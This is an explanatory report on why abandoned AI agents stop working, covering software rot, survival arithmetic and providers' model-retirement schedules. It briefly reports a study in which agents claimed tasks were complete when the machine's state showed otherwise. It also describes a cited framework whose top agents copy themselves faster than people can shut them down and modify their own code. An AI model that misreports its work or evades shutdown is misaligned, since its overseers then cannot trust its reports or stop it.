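# How software decay and model retirement limit the life of abandoned AI agents

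## What an abandoned agent needs to keep running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. People use agents for chores that recur for months or years, like sorting mail, watching prices or copying records from one website to another. Some agents keep running after the people who started them stop paying attention. They can last for a while, but they depend on a model, other people's code, websites and a machine, all of which change or wear out.

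"Agent" has no settled definition, according to *Further Details*, which accompanies the AI Agent Index's catalogue of 67 agents, but most accounts describe a loop. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that an agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. One small task may therefore take a dozen requests to the model, and the agent needs an answer to each.

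The model only turns input into output. The code around it, called the scaffold, sends it prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" only for the code that supplies tools and memory, and call the code that runs the agent's loop a "harness". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the connecting code together. The wider sense suits a study of decay because both kinds of code are ordinary software and fail in the same ways.

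The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent up and can change or stop it. The provider is the company that supplies the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the scaffold reaches it over the internet through an API (application programming interface), the fixed form in which one program sends requests to another. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run. If the model and the scaffold both run on a machine that the operator set up, the agent is self-hosted. (An operator can also pay a company to run an open-weight model, and the model is then a hosted one like any other.)

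### How agents lose their operators

An abandoned agent is still running, or set to run, but no person maintains or watches it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of any agent. But an agent with a little oversight isn't abandoned, because someone will notice if it goes silent for a week.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design about agents on blockchains, describes agents being abandoned when the owner dies, the owner loses the keys, or the group that owns the agent drifts apart. Agents in offices can also be abandoned when an employee leaves. Closing that employee's account does not stop an agent that signs in with its own credentials, according to NHIMG's *ghost agents expose a runtime governance gap in ai identity*. Sometimes the cause is missing code.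 TanStack's *Sandboxes (Advanced)*, the documentation of a programming toolkit, warns developers that an agent run to which no user returns needs a clean-up function to end it. Nothing schedules this function for them, and the time limit in the settings has no effect until the function runs.

None of these events changes the program. It keeps running as it did before the operator left, and the operator's absence makes a difference only when something breaks.

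An abandoned agent may stop working soon after people stop maintaining it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept agents running around the clock on rented virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had a timer that woke them every 30 minutes and a scheduler for jobs at set hours, but scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and people had to notice the failure, restart the job or prompt the agent by hand. Without this help, many of the scheduled jobs would not have run at all. People had also installed missing libraries during the set-up. The study can't show how quickly agents normally decay, because the framework, OpenClaw, was young, the team upgraded it halfway through, and twenty researchers were trying to break the agents.

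Decay is also only one of the ways in which an abandoned agent ends. An informal post by astral100 describes how the running process disappears when the operator walks away and the billing lapses. The same post tells of an agent whose operator shut it down over security concerns and kept only its memory files. Intruders can also exploit unwatched agents, which often hold live login tokens and open database connections. JumpCloud's *What Are Zombie Agents?* treats this as a serious weakness. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone who tops up its wallet decades later revives it. That is right about the wallet and the stored records, but whether the agent would then do anything depends on whether its model and the services it used still exist. This report covers that kind of decay, which can end an agent even when its bills are paid,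 no intruder comes and nobody shuts it down.

### Two example agents

Two invented agents with the same task serve as examples throughout. Every morning, a public agency posts a river's level on its website. Each agent reads the figure, logs in to the websites of two angling clubs, and enters the figure and the date in a form on each. No step needs a person, so the task remains useful after the operator has gone.

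Agent A runs on a rented server in a data centre and calls a hosted model. Its operator has pinned the model, so every request specifies one snapshot (a fixed, dated version) instead of an alias, which is a name the provider can point at a newer version. Agent B runs on a desktop computer in its operator's home, with an open-weight model on the disk and a graphics card to run it. Both scaffolds control an ordinary Chrome browser, and automatic payments cover both agents' bills.

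| What the agent depends on | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A snapshot on the provider's computers | A file on the home computer's disk |
| Software that runs the model | The provider's | A local program and the graphics card's driver |
| Libraries, programming language, browser | Installed on the server | Installed on the home computer |
| Web services | The model's API; the internet's address directory | The internet's address directory |
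| Web pages | The river page and two club forms | The same |
| Credentials | API key; two club passwords | Two club passwords |
| Machine | Rented server | Home computer and router |
| Electricity and connection | The data centre's | The household's |
| Money | Server rent; a charge for each model request | Power and broadband bills |

Much of what is listed in Agent A's column depends on paid staff. The data centre replaces failed disks, and the provider keeps the model running until it retires the snapshot. Agent B's model has no retirement date, but Agent B has no paid staff to keep it running.

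### Software rot

Most of the items in the table fail through software rot, in which unchanged software loses function, mostly because its surroundings change. A program can also degrade on its own, for instance by slowly filling up its memory. *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021) describes software as a stack, with a project's own scripts at the top, shared libraries below them, and the operating system and hardware at the bottom. The lower layers change over time, which can break a script that nobody has touched.

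Both example agents use Chrome, which a script cannot control directly. The script sends commands through a small program called ChromeDriver, whose version has to match the browser's. Selenium, an open-source project for controlling browsers from code, describes how this setup breaks. A programmer installs ChromeDriver 113 alongside Chrome 113, and the script works. Chrome then silently updates itself to version 115, and the unchanged script halts with the message "This version of ChromeDriver only supports Chrome version 113". *Error caused by version mismatch between Chrome and ChromeDriver*, a programmer's short note, reports the same failure with version 84, in a program that had worked an hour before.

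There are two remedies, and neither is permanent. The first is automatic updating. Newer releases of Selenium check which version of Chrome is installed, find the matching driver in an online list and download it. Selenium's *The two-week Flutter* therefore calls Chrome's move to a release every two weeks, from September 2026, a "non-event" for anyone with a recent version of Selenium. But this remedy depends on where drivers are published. After version 114, the ChromeDriver team stopped publishing them in the old place, and users had to update Selenium's automatic tool to keep it working with Chrome. The second remedy is pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version. Google's *Chrome for Testing* describes an edition of the browser made for this purpose, without automatic updates. A pinned browser and driver will always match each other, but the websites they visit will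 keep changing.

### Three outcomes, and the working life

A fault of this kind can leave an agent in one of three conditions. In the simplest, the scaffold has no code to handle the ChromeDriver error, so the process ends and no longer appears in the machine's list of running programs.

The agent may instead keep running while every action fails. Careful programmers write scaffolds that catch errors and try again later. Once the provider has retired Agent A's snapshot, such a scaffold will send its request each morning, log the error and try again the next day, for as long as the server has power.

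The last possibility is that the agent runs but does its task worse or wrongly. Suppose the river agency starts to give the level in centimetres instead of metres. The agent may copy the new number into both forms, the forms may accept it, and the log will show a success. This is a silent failure, in which the program seems to work. Ordinary software can fail this way too. *An introduction to Docker for reproducible research* (2014) notes that a library update can change a program's results as well as break it. Agents have a further source of silent failure, because a language model writes their reports. Shapira and colleagues documented several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the machine contradicted the report. Those agents were weeks old at most and had not decayed, but similar false reports from an old agent would hide its decay.

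Because a model is flexible, a larger share of its failures are probably of this last kind. A fixed script that looks for a box labelled "Level" stops when the club renames the box. A model may correctly match the new label, "Gauge reading", to the old one, which extends the agent's life. It may also choose the wrong box, in which case the agent keeps running but records false data.

An agent's working life is the time during which it still completes its task, and it can end years before the agent stops running. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that an agent may count as "running" while it only holds its stored state and waits for a chance to act, without using the processor. An entry in a list of processes or a paid server bill is therefore poor evidence that the agent is getting anything done. The first two outcomes, when permanent, end the working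 life on a definite day, but gradual worsening does not. If one angling club closes its website, the agent still does half its task, so anyone giving a figure for its working life has to decide whether half is enough.

### One morning's work

Agent A's cycle starts at seven. In the order in which things can go wrong:

1. The server's scheduler starts the scaffold. For this the server must be on, its clock must be right, its disk must have free space, and the schedule must have survived the last restart. Schedules do not always survive. Cloudflare's *long running agents* warns that when its platform suspends or evicts an agent, the stored data remain but running timers and unfinished requests are lost. An agent whose next wake-up existed only as a timer in memory never wakes again.
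2. The scaffold loads the programming language, its libraries, its notes from earlier days and its passwords. An automatic system update may have replaced one of these. When version 3.10 of the Python language dropped some old names from its standard library, the package python-leather no longer ran, as Debian's *Add Python 3.10 support* records. Python's developers had marked those names for removal beforehand, but a warning helps only where somebody reads it.
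3. The scaffold looks up the address of the model's API, opens an encrypted connection, checks the certificate that proves the other side's identity, and sends the instructions together with its API key and the name of the snapshot. The address, the certificate check, the key, the format of the request, the account balance and the snapshot can each fail separately. Nothing that happens on the server can bring back a retired snapshot.
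4. The model replies that it wants to open the river page, and the scaffold starts the browser through its driver. The two versions may not match. The page may have moved or vanished, or a check against automated visitors may block the way. Even a pop-up advertisement can derail a whole task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though that finding concerns agents older than the current ones.
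5. The scaffold sends the contents of the page to the model, which picks out the river level. The page may by now show another unit, another measuring station or last year's figure.
6. The agent logs in to each club's website and fills in the form. A password may have expired. The site may want a code that it has just sent to the operator's phone, and nobody is there to read it. A new compulsory field may ask for something the agent does not know.
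7. The agent checks for a confirmation and writes the result to its log. It may take an error page for a confirmation, and the log itself grows a little every day on a disk that nobody clears.

Steps 3 to 6 overlap in practice, because the scaffold goes back to the model after every click. If the connection drops for ten seconds, the agent can lose that morning's reading. It loses nothing more if the scaffold tries again the next day, but if the error ends the program and nothing restarts it, the agent stops permanently. For an agent with an operator who can restart it, this is a minor nuisance.

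Agent B goes through the same steps that morning, except for the third. Its scaffold sends the instructions to a program on the same computer, which has loaded the model's file into the graphics card's memory. There is no key to expire, no charge and no provider who can withdraw the model. But the disk can damage the file, the card can overheat, and an update can make the card's driver incompatible with the program that runs the model. The first step is also riskier, because after a power cut the computer may stay off until somebody presses the power button, or it may start and then wait for the password to its encrypted disk. The router has to recover as well.

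The two agents share every point of failure from the browser onwards. If one of the angling clubs replaces its form with one that neither model can handle, both agents will fail at that half of the task on the same morning.

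## How failure rates and fixed dates set a lifespan

An agent that depends on a dozen things stops working when any one of them has a lasting failure. A forecast of its lifespan must therefore combine slow decay, sudden breakage and dates set in advance. Software engineers have long had theories of how software decays, and reliability engineering has a simple formula for a machine that needs all its parts.

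### Why unchanged programs get worse

*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes two ways that programs age. The first is "lack of movement", when the owners fail to modify a program as needs change. The second is "ignorant surgery", when people who don't understand the original design modify it, and each change makes the next one harder. Parnas accepts that a program is a piece of mathematics, which doesn't decay, and that a program that is correct today will be correct in 100 years, but he thinks this is beside the point.

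An abandoned agent mostly escapes ignorant surgery, because nobody changes its code unless the agent edits it itself. Lack of movement is the greater danger. Parnas gives the example of a program he wrote in 1960, which would still do its job perfectly "if I could find a Bendix computer", but which nobody would want to use. He worried about users' rising expectations, but nobody is watching an abandoned agent and growing dissatisfied with it, so losing the machine it runs on is the more serious problem.

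Meir Lehman also attributed software decay to changes in a program's surroundings. He distinguished S-type programs, which a fixed specification defines completely, from E-type programs, which automate some human activity in the real world. A function that converts centimetres to metres is S-type and never needs to change. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (Lehman, 1996) states eight laws that apply only to E-type programs. Under the first, such a program becomes "progressively less satisfactory" unless people keep adapting it. The seventh is a similar law about declining quality. Lehman's explanation is that every program contains assumptions about the world, some of which its programmers made without noticing. As the world changes, more of these assumptions become false, and nobody can predict what the program will do when it relies on a false one.

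Both example agents are E-type, even though much of their code is not. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of a 1980 paper by Lehman, quotes his claim that programmers can always divide an E-type program until every module is S-type. Every module of an agent could therefore remain correct forever while the agent as a whole failed, because the modules' specifications no longer matched the websites.

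The evidence for the first law is fairly good. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of studies. In one of them, a 1988 thesis on Unix, all three families of the operating system followed the first law, but only the commercial family followed the others. The evidence for the seventh law is weaker, and a 2010 study of Linux found quality rising. But programmers were working on Linux throughout, so its improvement doesn't show what happens to programs that nobody adapts. The other studies in the review that followed programs from release to release have the same limitation. The laws also don't give a rate of decay. Lehman admitted that he had studied about five systems and had some twenty data points at best.

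Maintenance took up about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977, according to *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980). This figure gives a rough idea of how much work an abandoned program goes without. Lehman counted improvements and extensions as maintenance, so the share spent only on keeping programs working was smaller.

### Ageing inside a running program

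A program has a memory leak when it keeps asking the operating system for memory and fails to give all of it back. Eventually the machine slows down or the program crashes. Log files can fill a disk in a similar way. Parnas called this "kidney failure" and argued that it was not ageing, because it can happen at any age and is easier to cure, but later researchers called it "software aging". Castelli and colleagues (2001) list leaked memory, files left locked, corrupted data and accumulated rounding errors among its causes, and mention telephone billing programs that crashed or hung after running for some time.

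The usual fix is a restart. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed deliberately stopping a program and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. A server would restart when it was least busy, and a long calculation would resume from a saved checkpoint. Because restarts take up working time, they derived the conditions under which restarting is worthwhile, and they reported on its use in an AT&T system that collected billing data. An agent that works a few minutes a day loses almost no working time to a restart. The scheduler in both example agents starts a fresh scaffold every morning, which clears any leak in the scaffold. But Agent B's model program stays loaded between mornings and can leak for months unless the operator scheduled a restart for it before leaving.

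Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995) write in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* that restarting the software prevents "(or at least postpones)" the crash. When a disk is filling up, a restart may not even postpone the crash, because the log files survive it. Suppose each morning's logs and saved pages take up 50 megabytes and the disk has 20 gigabytes free. The disk will be full after 400 days, or about 13 months. At 5 megabytes a day, it would last about 11 years. A disk that fills at a steady rate therefore has a fixed date when it will be full, which the operator could work out in advance even though nobody announces it.

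Restarting does not fix failures caused by a redesigned form or a retired model. It can even make a program fail sooner, because a program that has run for months may still be using an old library from memory and will load the incompatible new one when it restarts.

### The survival formula

No one can know in advance when most failures will happen, but they can have a rate. A part's failure rate is the chance per unit of time that it will fail, given that it still works. If the rate is a constant λ per year and a period of t years is divided into n short steps, the part survives each step with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the steps become shorter, this approaches the exponential function exp(−λt).

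Now suppose that the agent needs all of its k parts and that they fail independently. The chance that every part still works is the product of the separate chances, and multiplying exponentials adds their rates:

S(t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ) × t) before the earliest fixed date

S(t) = 0 from that date on

S(t) is the chance that the agent still does its task after t years. If the agent has six parts, each with a failure rate of 5% a year (chosen only for easy arithmetic), the combined rate is 30% a year. The right-hand column also includes the effect of a model retirement 14 months after the operator leaves.

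| Time since the operator left | Still working, no fixed date | Still working, fixed date at 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86% | 86% |
| 1 year | 74% | 74% |
| 2 years | 55% | 0% |
| 5 years | 22% | 0% |
| 10 years | 5% | 0% |

Each of these parts would last 20 years on average. An agent that needs all six lasts 40 months on average if it has no fixed retirement date, and half of such agents fail within 28 months. If the model is retired at 14 months, 70% of the agents are still working just before then, and they all stop when it is retired. The average life of all the agents is then just under 12 months.

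The retirement date also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving every failure rate doubles the average life of the agent without a date to 80 months, but adds only about one month to that of the agent with a date. Moving the retirement from 14 months to 28, at the original failure rates, raises the second agent's average life to 20 months.

### What a fallback changes

A fallback is a second part that takes over when the first one fails, so the agent loses that function only when both have failed. Suppose one of the six parts has a fallback that also fails at 5% a year. The chance that at least one of the pair still works after five years is 95%, compared with 78% for a single part. The chance that the whole agent still works rises only from 22% to 27%, because the other five parts have no fallback. Duplicating all six would raise it to 74%, but an operator can't duplicate some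 parts, such as an angling club's form.

A fallback model does more for an agent with a fixed date. If Agent A can switch to a second hosted model that its provider will retire at 30 months, the later date sets the limit. Average life rises from 12 months to 21, ignoring other ways the second model might fail. The operator must write the switch into the scaffold before leaving, and something has to trigger it. The error returned by a retired model is easy to detect, but a model that fills in the wrong box returns no error, so the agent never tries the fallback.

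### What remains when the operator leaves

A model's retirement date does not depend on the age of the agent using it. If a provider offers a snapshot for 24 months and the operator leaves ten months after its release, the agent has at most 14 months left, whether it had already run for nine months or for a week. If operators are equally likely to leave at any point in a model's life, the model will on average have half its life left when they do, or 12 months in this example. The true average may be lower, since people who are losing interest in an agent probably stop moving it to newer models before they leave. The provider may not have announced the retirement date when the operator leaves, but this makes no difference if nobody is left to act on the announcement.

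With a constant failure rate, by contrast, a part that has worked for three years is as likely to survive another year as a new one, because exp(−λ(3 + 1)) divided by exp(−3λ) is exp(−λ). On this model, Agent B loses nothing by having run for years under its operator's care, provided that everything works on the day the operator leaves. But Agent A loses a month of its possible remaining life for every month its operator stays on without changing the snapshot.

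### Where the formula is weakest

The parts do not fail independently. One power cut can damage both a disk and a router, and one browser update can break several libraries. These shared causes make the formula too pessimistic about parts that the agent needs. If the six parts always failed together, the combined rate would be 5% instead of 30%, and 95% of agents would survive the first year instead of 74%. For fallbacks, shared causes make the formula too optimistic. A second model from the same provider doesn't help when the payment card expires, because the agent loses access to both models.

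The assumption of constant rates is harder to judge. Lehman's argument about outdated assumptions suggests that rates rise with age. Suppose the combined rate starts at 15% a year and climbs steadily by 15 percentage points each year. After two years 55% of agents are still working, as in the table, but after five years only 7% are, compared with 22% in the table. A five-year forecast that assumed a constant rate, based on two years of observation, could therefore overestimate how many agents would still be working.

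Differences between agents produce the opposite error. If half of them have a combined rate of 10% a year and the other half 50%, the average at the start is still 30%. But the agents with the higher rate tend to fail early, and after ten years 19% of the whole group still work, nearly four times the figure in the table. A few very old survivors can therefore exist even if the typical agent has a short life.

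The formula also treats the first failure as final, although restarts, retries and automatic updates can fix some failures without an operator. If they fix nine failures in ten, the combined rate falls from 30% to 3% a year, and the average life without a fixed date grows from 40 months to 33 years. But if the model is retired at 14 months, the average is still a little under 14 months. An agent that calls a hosted model can therefore last for long only if that model can be replaced.

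### Whether an agent can outlive its parts

Two papers from 2026 differ on what long life requires. Hu and Fangting hold that an agent on a blockchain can only go bankrupt, and they attribute its permanence to the infrastructure. Their agent earns money and buys computing, storage and the use of a model from networks that sell them by contract, so it persists as long as somebody keeps the chain running. In the formula's terms, they treat lack of money as a failure that anyone can reverse, and the chain as a part that almost never fails. They mention that "models are deprecated and swapped" only as one reason why an agent's behaviour drifts after its owner's death, and they don't explain who swaps them. Their paper is built around a fictional technical standard from 2035 and offers no measurements of how long agents last.

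In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of independence and require an agent to maintain itself to reach the highest. An agent at Level 1 uses tools but depends on a human sponsor. At Level 2 it earns at least what it costs to run, and at Level 3 it also copies itself to new machines faster than others can shut the copies down. Level 4 adds "adaptive self-modification", in which the agent monitors its own results, proposes a change to its code or tools, tests and installs the change, and reverses it if performance drops. They argue that agents need this because platforms change their policies and APIs evolve, which describes software rot without using the term.

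The formula supports their claim that the last step is necessary. Copies protect an agent against the loss of a machine, but copies that run the same code with the same pinned model snapshot all fail on the day the snapshot is retired, and any new copy started after that fails immediately.

Whether agents can do this upkeep is less clear. Qu and colleagues argue that the techniques for Level 4 already exist, but they also call reliable self-modification an open problem because an agent's attempts to improve itself can break things it used to do well. This is similar to Parnas's "ignorant surgery", except that the agent is changing itself. Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring how soon the fixed dates arrive, how high the failure rates are, and how often agents repair themselves successfully.

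Agent A might be able to replace its snapshot by changing one line of its settings, but it has to do this during the notice period or have a second model ready, because after the retirement it has no model left to work out what went wrong. Agent B keeps its model and can attempt a repair on any morning, as long as the computer runs, but the model's training doesn't cover later changes to the websites and software the agent uses.

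## When providers switch off their models

Most of the main hosted models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025 stay available for about 12 to 21 months. The providers usually publish the end dates beforehand so that operators can switch to another model. An abandoned agent has no operator to make the switch, so it needs a fallback in its scaffold or a provider that substitutes another model.

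### Lifecycle states and notice

OpenAI sorts its models into three states. An active model has no retirement date, a deprecated model has one, and a model that has been shut down (OpenAI's term for retired) no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses similar states and adds "legacy" for models that Anthropic no longer updates and might deprecate later. A deprecated model still answers requests, so an agent that looks only at the answers gets no warning that the model will be retired.

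OpenAI's minimum notice depends on the type of model. Generally available models get at least six months, specialised variants and image models at least three, and preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods over safety or compliance concerns. The six-month minimum is not fully reliable even without such concerns. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that two generally available models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, would shut down on 14 January 2027, and it lists no safety or compliance reason beside the dates. The shortest notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a history of its withdrawals, was three days, for its Codex coding models in March 2023.

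Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Claude Opus 3 got six months in 2025, but every retirement date that Anthropic has set since December 2025 falls 60 to 62 days after the notice. Anthropic also publishes a "not sooner than" date for each active model, one year after its release. This date is a minimum. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its date on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as active in November. But endoflife.date, a public tracker of software support dates, lists 15 October as the end of the model's support, so a scaffold that relied on the tracker would have stopped using a model that still worked.

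The shutdown dates in Google's *Gemini deprecations* are also the earliest possible ones. Google promises to announce the exact date in advance but doesn't say how far in advance. It can give little notice for preview models. On 26 February 2026, it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later.

The notice period mainly helps an abandoned agent by guaranteeing it a minimum life. If Agent A's operator leaves while its Claude model has no retirement date, the model should last at least another 60 days, or until its "not sooner than" date if that is later. OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers who use a deprecated model, but with the operator gone, the email will probably go unread unless the agent has access to the operator's inbox.

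### How long models have lasted

The table shows the lifespans of 16 models, in order of release. Release dates for OpenAI's models come from the snapshots' names and announcements. Those for Claude models come from endoflife.date, as does the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.5. Retirement dates from 30 November 2026 onwards are scheduled.

| Model | Release | Retirement | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
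| GPT-4, first snapshot | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4, second snapshot | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| Claude 2.0 | 11 July 2023 | 21 July 2025 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, last snapshot | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
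| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 (another model takes over) | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
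| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 14 |

This table exaggerates how much model lifetimes have shortened since 2023. It includes a model released in late 2025 only if the provider has already set an end date, so any long-lived models from that period are missing.

Leaving out models without a retirement date makes little difference to the average lifespan of Claude models. The four that Anthropic released in the first half of 2024 lasted 20 months on average. Anthropic released seven in 2025, and the six with retirement dates average 13 months. If the seventh, Haiku 4.5, lasts 25 months, as Claude Haiku 3 did, the 2025 average will rise to just under 15. The average lifespan has therefore fallen by at least a quarter, unless Haiku 4.5 sets a record. It doesn't seem to be falling any further, since the two latest models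 with retirement dates have lifespans of 14 months each.

The trend at OpenAI is less clear. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months, less than half as long as GPT-4, but GPT-4 lasted unusually long. Two snapshots of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March and June 2023, lasted 18 and 15 months, according to the dates in OpenAI's history. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had no retirement date as of November 2026. If OpenAI gives the full six months' notice, it will last at least 17 months. OpenAI's newer models are therefore lasting about as long as its cheaper models did in 2023, but nobody knows yet how long its 2026 models will last.

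If the operator leaves at a random point in the model's life, a Claude model that lasts 13 months has six or seven months left on average, and a model like GPT-5 has about eight.

### Withdrawals around the model

A provider can also shut down a service that an agent depends on while keeping the agent's model available. OpenAI's Assistants API stored an agent's instructions and conversations on OpenAI's servers, so the scaffold didn't have to. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut the API down on 26 August 2026. The two newer APIs that replaced it took requests in a different form, so an agent that used the old API needed new code even if the same model was available through the new ones.

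OpenAI scheduled two more withdrawals for 30 November 2026, with about six months' notice. One is Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling agents, whose users have to move their agents to a code library or another OpenAI product. The other is stored prompts, which let a scaffold refer to instructions saved at OpenAI instead of sending the text. If Agent A's instructions were stored this way, its requests would refer to instructions that no longer existed. An operator who still maintained the agent could easily fix this by copying the text into the scaffold.

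Google's newer interfaces can change faster. On 6 May 2026, Google announced a new format for requests and responses in its Interactions API and planned to remove the old one on 8 June, 33 days later.

Anthropic manages such changes with dated API versions. Each request specifies a version, and Anthropic promises that it will generally not break usage that follows the documentation. Version 2026-10-21 removed the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Many scaffolds set it to zero to make an agent more consistent, but under the new version, any request that includes the setting gets an error. Under older versions, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude 4.7 and later models return the error, and only when the setting differs from its default. Scripps AI Enablement's *Claude API* describes a stricter rule, in which Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject even the default value.

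An old agent on an old model should therefore keep working after the removal if its libraries are also pinned to old versions. Anthropic released new versions of its code libraries on the same day, and these send the new API version by default, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. A scaffold that installs the newest library each time it starts will begin to fail if it sends a temperature, even though neither its code nor its model has changed.

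An intermediary can hide the problem. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, ignores the temperature setting when a request goes to Claude Sonnet 5, and the request still succeeds. Losing the setting is probably harmless for an agent that copies a river level into a form.

These changes also make a retired model harder to replace, because changing the model name in the settings file may not be enough. Anthropic warns that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can break on Haiku 5.5. The newer model can reject the temperature setting, the old way of limiting how much the model reasons before it answers, and requests in which the scaffold has written the beginning of the model's reply. It also rejects an older version of the computer-control tool. A fallback model from the same provider can therefore fail on its first request unless the operator tested it with the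 scaffold before leaving.

A provider may also close the fallback model to new users. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to users who had actively used them before. *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a post on Google's forum, describes a developer starting a new project and getting a "not found" error, although Google's documentation still listed the model as available. OpenAI restricted several older models in the same way in June 2024. An operator could guard against this by having the scaffold send the fallback model a real request from time to time.

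### Aliases and automatic replacement

An alias can keep an agent running after the provider retires a model snapshot, but only if the provider points the alias at a newer model. Google moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Agents using the alias got the new model each time without any change to their settings.

Many other aliases point to a single model and stop working when the provider retires it. OpenAI's aliases gpt-4 and o1 were due to shut down with their snapshots on 23 October 2026. The aliases for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 failed with their snapshots on 15 June 2026, according to Scripps AI Enablement. Even aliases with "latest" in their names can end, as OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest did in February 2026. Attentive operators can still find the lists confusing. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's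 developer forum, a user points out that an email from OpenAI announced the end of the alias gpt-4-turbo without mentioning the snapshot behind it. The same email gave an October shutdown date for a model that OpenAI had already switched off in March.

Google now redirects requests for some retired models. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was less than five months old, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old. Since that day it has sent requests for them to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Both retired models were available for far less time than any other generally available model mentioned here, and Google gave no notice period. But an agent that called either model probably kept working, because its requests still got answers.

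Redirecting requests to a newer model doesn't always keep an agent working. From 1 December 2026, Google will send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charge the newer model's prices. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, lists changes that can break old code. The newer model no longer accepts temperature and related settings, and has stricter rules for function calling, which lets a model use tools through the scaffold. A simple chatbot may never use function calling, but an agent depends on it at almost every step. Some agents will probably fail on the day of the switch, even though Google will still accept the old model's name.

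What happens when a model retires also depends on the service through which the agent reaches it. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired Gemini model typically returns a "not found" error. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has let customers choose in advance whether Azure upgrades the model as soon as a new default version appears, only when the old version expires, or never. If the customer chooses never, the agent stops when the model retires. Upgrading at expiry suits an agent whose operator expects to lose interest, because it keeps the tested model for as long as possible and then replaces it.

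Pinning an agent to a model snapshot, as Agent A's operator did, makes sense while someone is there to choose the next one. Once the operator has gone, the agent is certain to fail on the snapshot's retirement date unless the provider redirects its requests. If a replacement model takes over automatically, the agent may do the task correctly or fail silently.

### Other hosts and preserved weights

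The same model can have different retirement dates on different clouds. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms that it runs itself, including one on Amazon's cloud and one on Google's. Amazon Bedrock and the version of the service that Google manages have their own schedules. *Model Support Policy*, from the smaller cloud company DigitalOcean, gives 25 February 2026 as the end of support for Claude Opus 3, seven weeks after Anthropic retired the model on its own API. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 the difference is nearly four months. An agent with accounts on two clouds could gain only weeks or months this way.

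OpenAI also sometimes lets a customer keep using a model after closing it to everyone else, if the customer pays for dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for that customer. The customer has to arrange this with OpenAI's sales department. An abandoned agent could benefit only if its operator had made the arrangement before leaving and the payments continued.

A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model can still retire it. DigitalOcean typically supports the two or three latest stable versions of a model, and gives Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 as an example. It sends one email 14 days before a retirement and another 7 days before. The 14 days are less than a quarter of Anthropic's minimum notice. After the retirement, requests return a "not found" error. Every model on DigitalOcean's list of retirements so far is a Claude model, so the list doesn't show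 how long its open-weight models last. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives a shutdown date of 20 August 2025 for Mistral Nemo, 13 months after the model's release and 51 days after Google Cloud deprecated it. The page calls the model proprietary, but its developer, Mistral AI, had published the weights.

Anyone with a copy of those weights could keep running Mistral Nemo, and an operator could have moved an agent to another host by changing the address, the key and perhaps the model's name. An abandoned agent can't make this switch unless its scaffold already contains the second host's details. Agent B has its own copy of its model, so it doesn't need a host.

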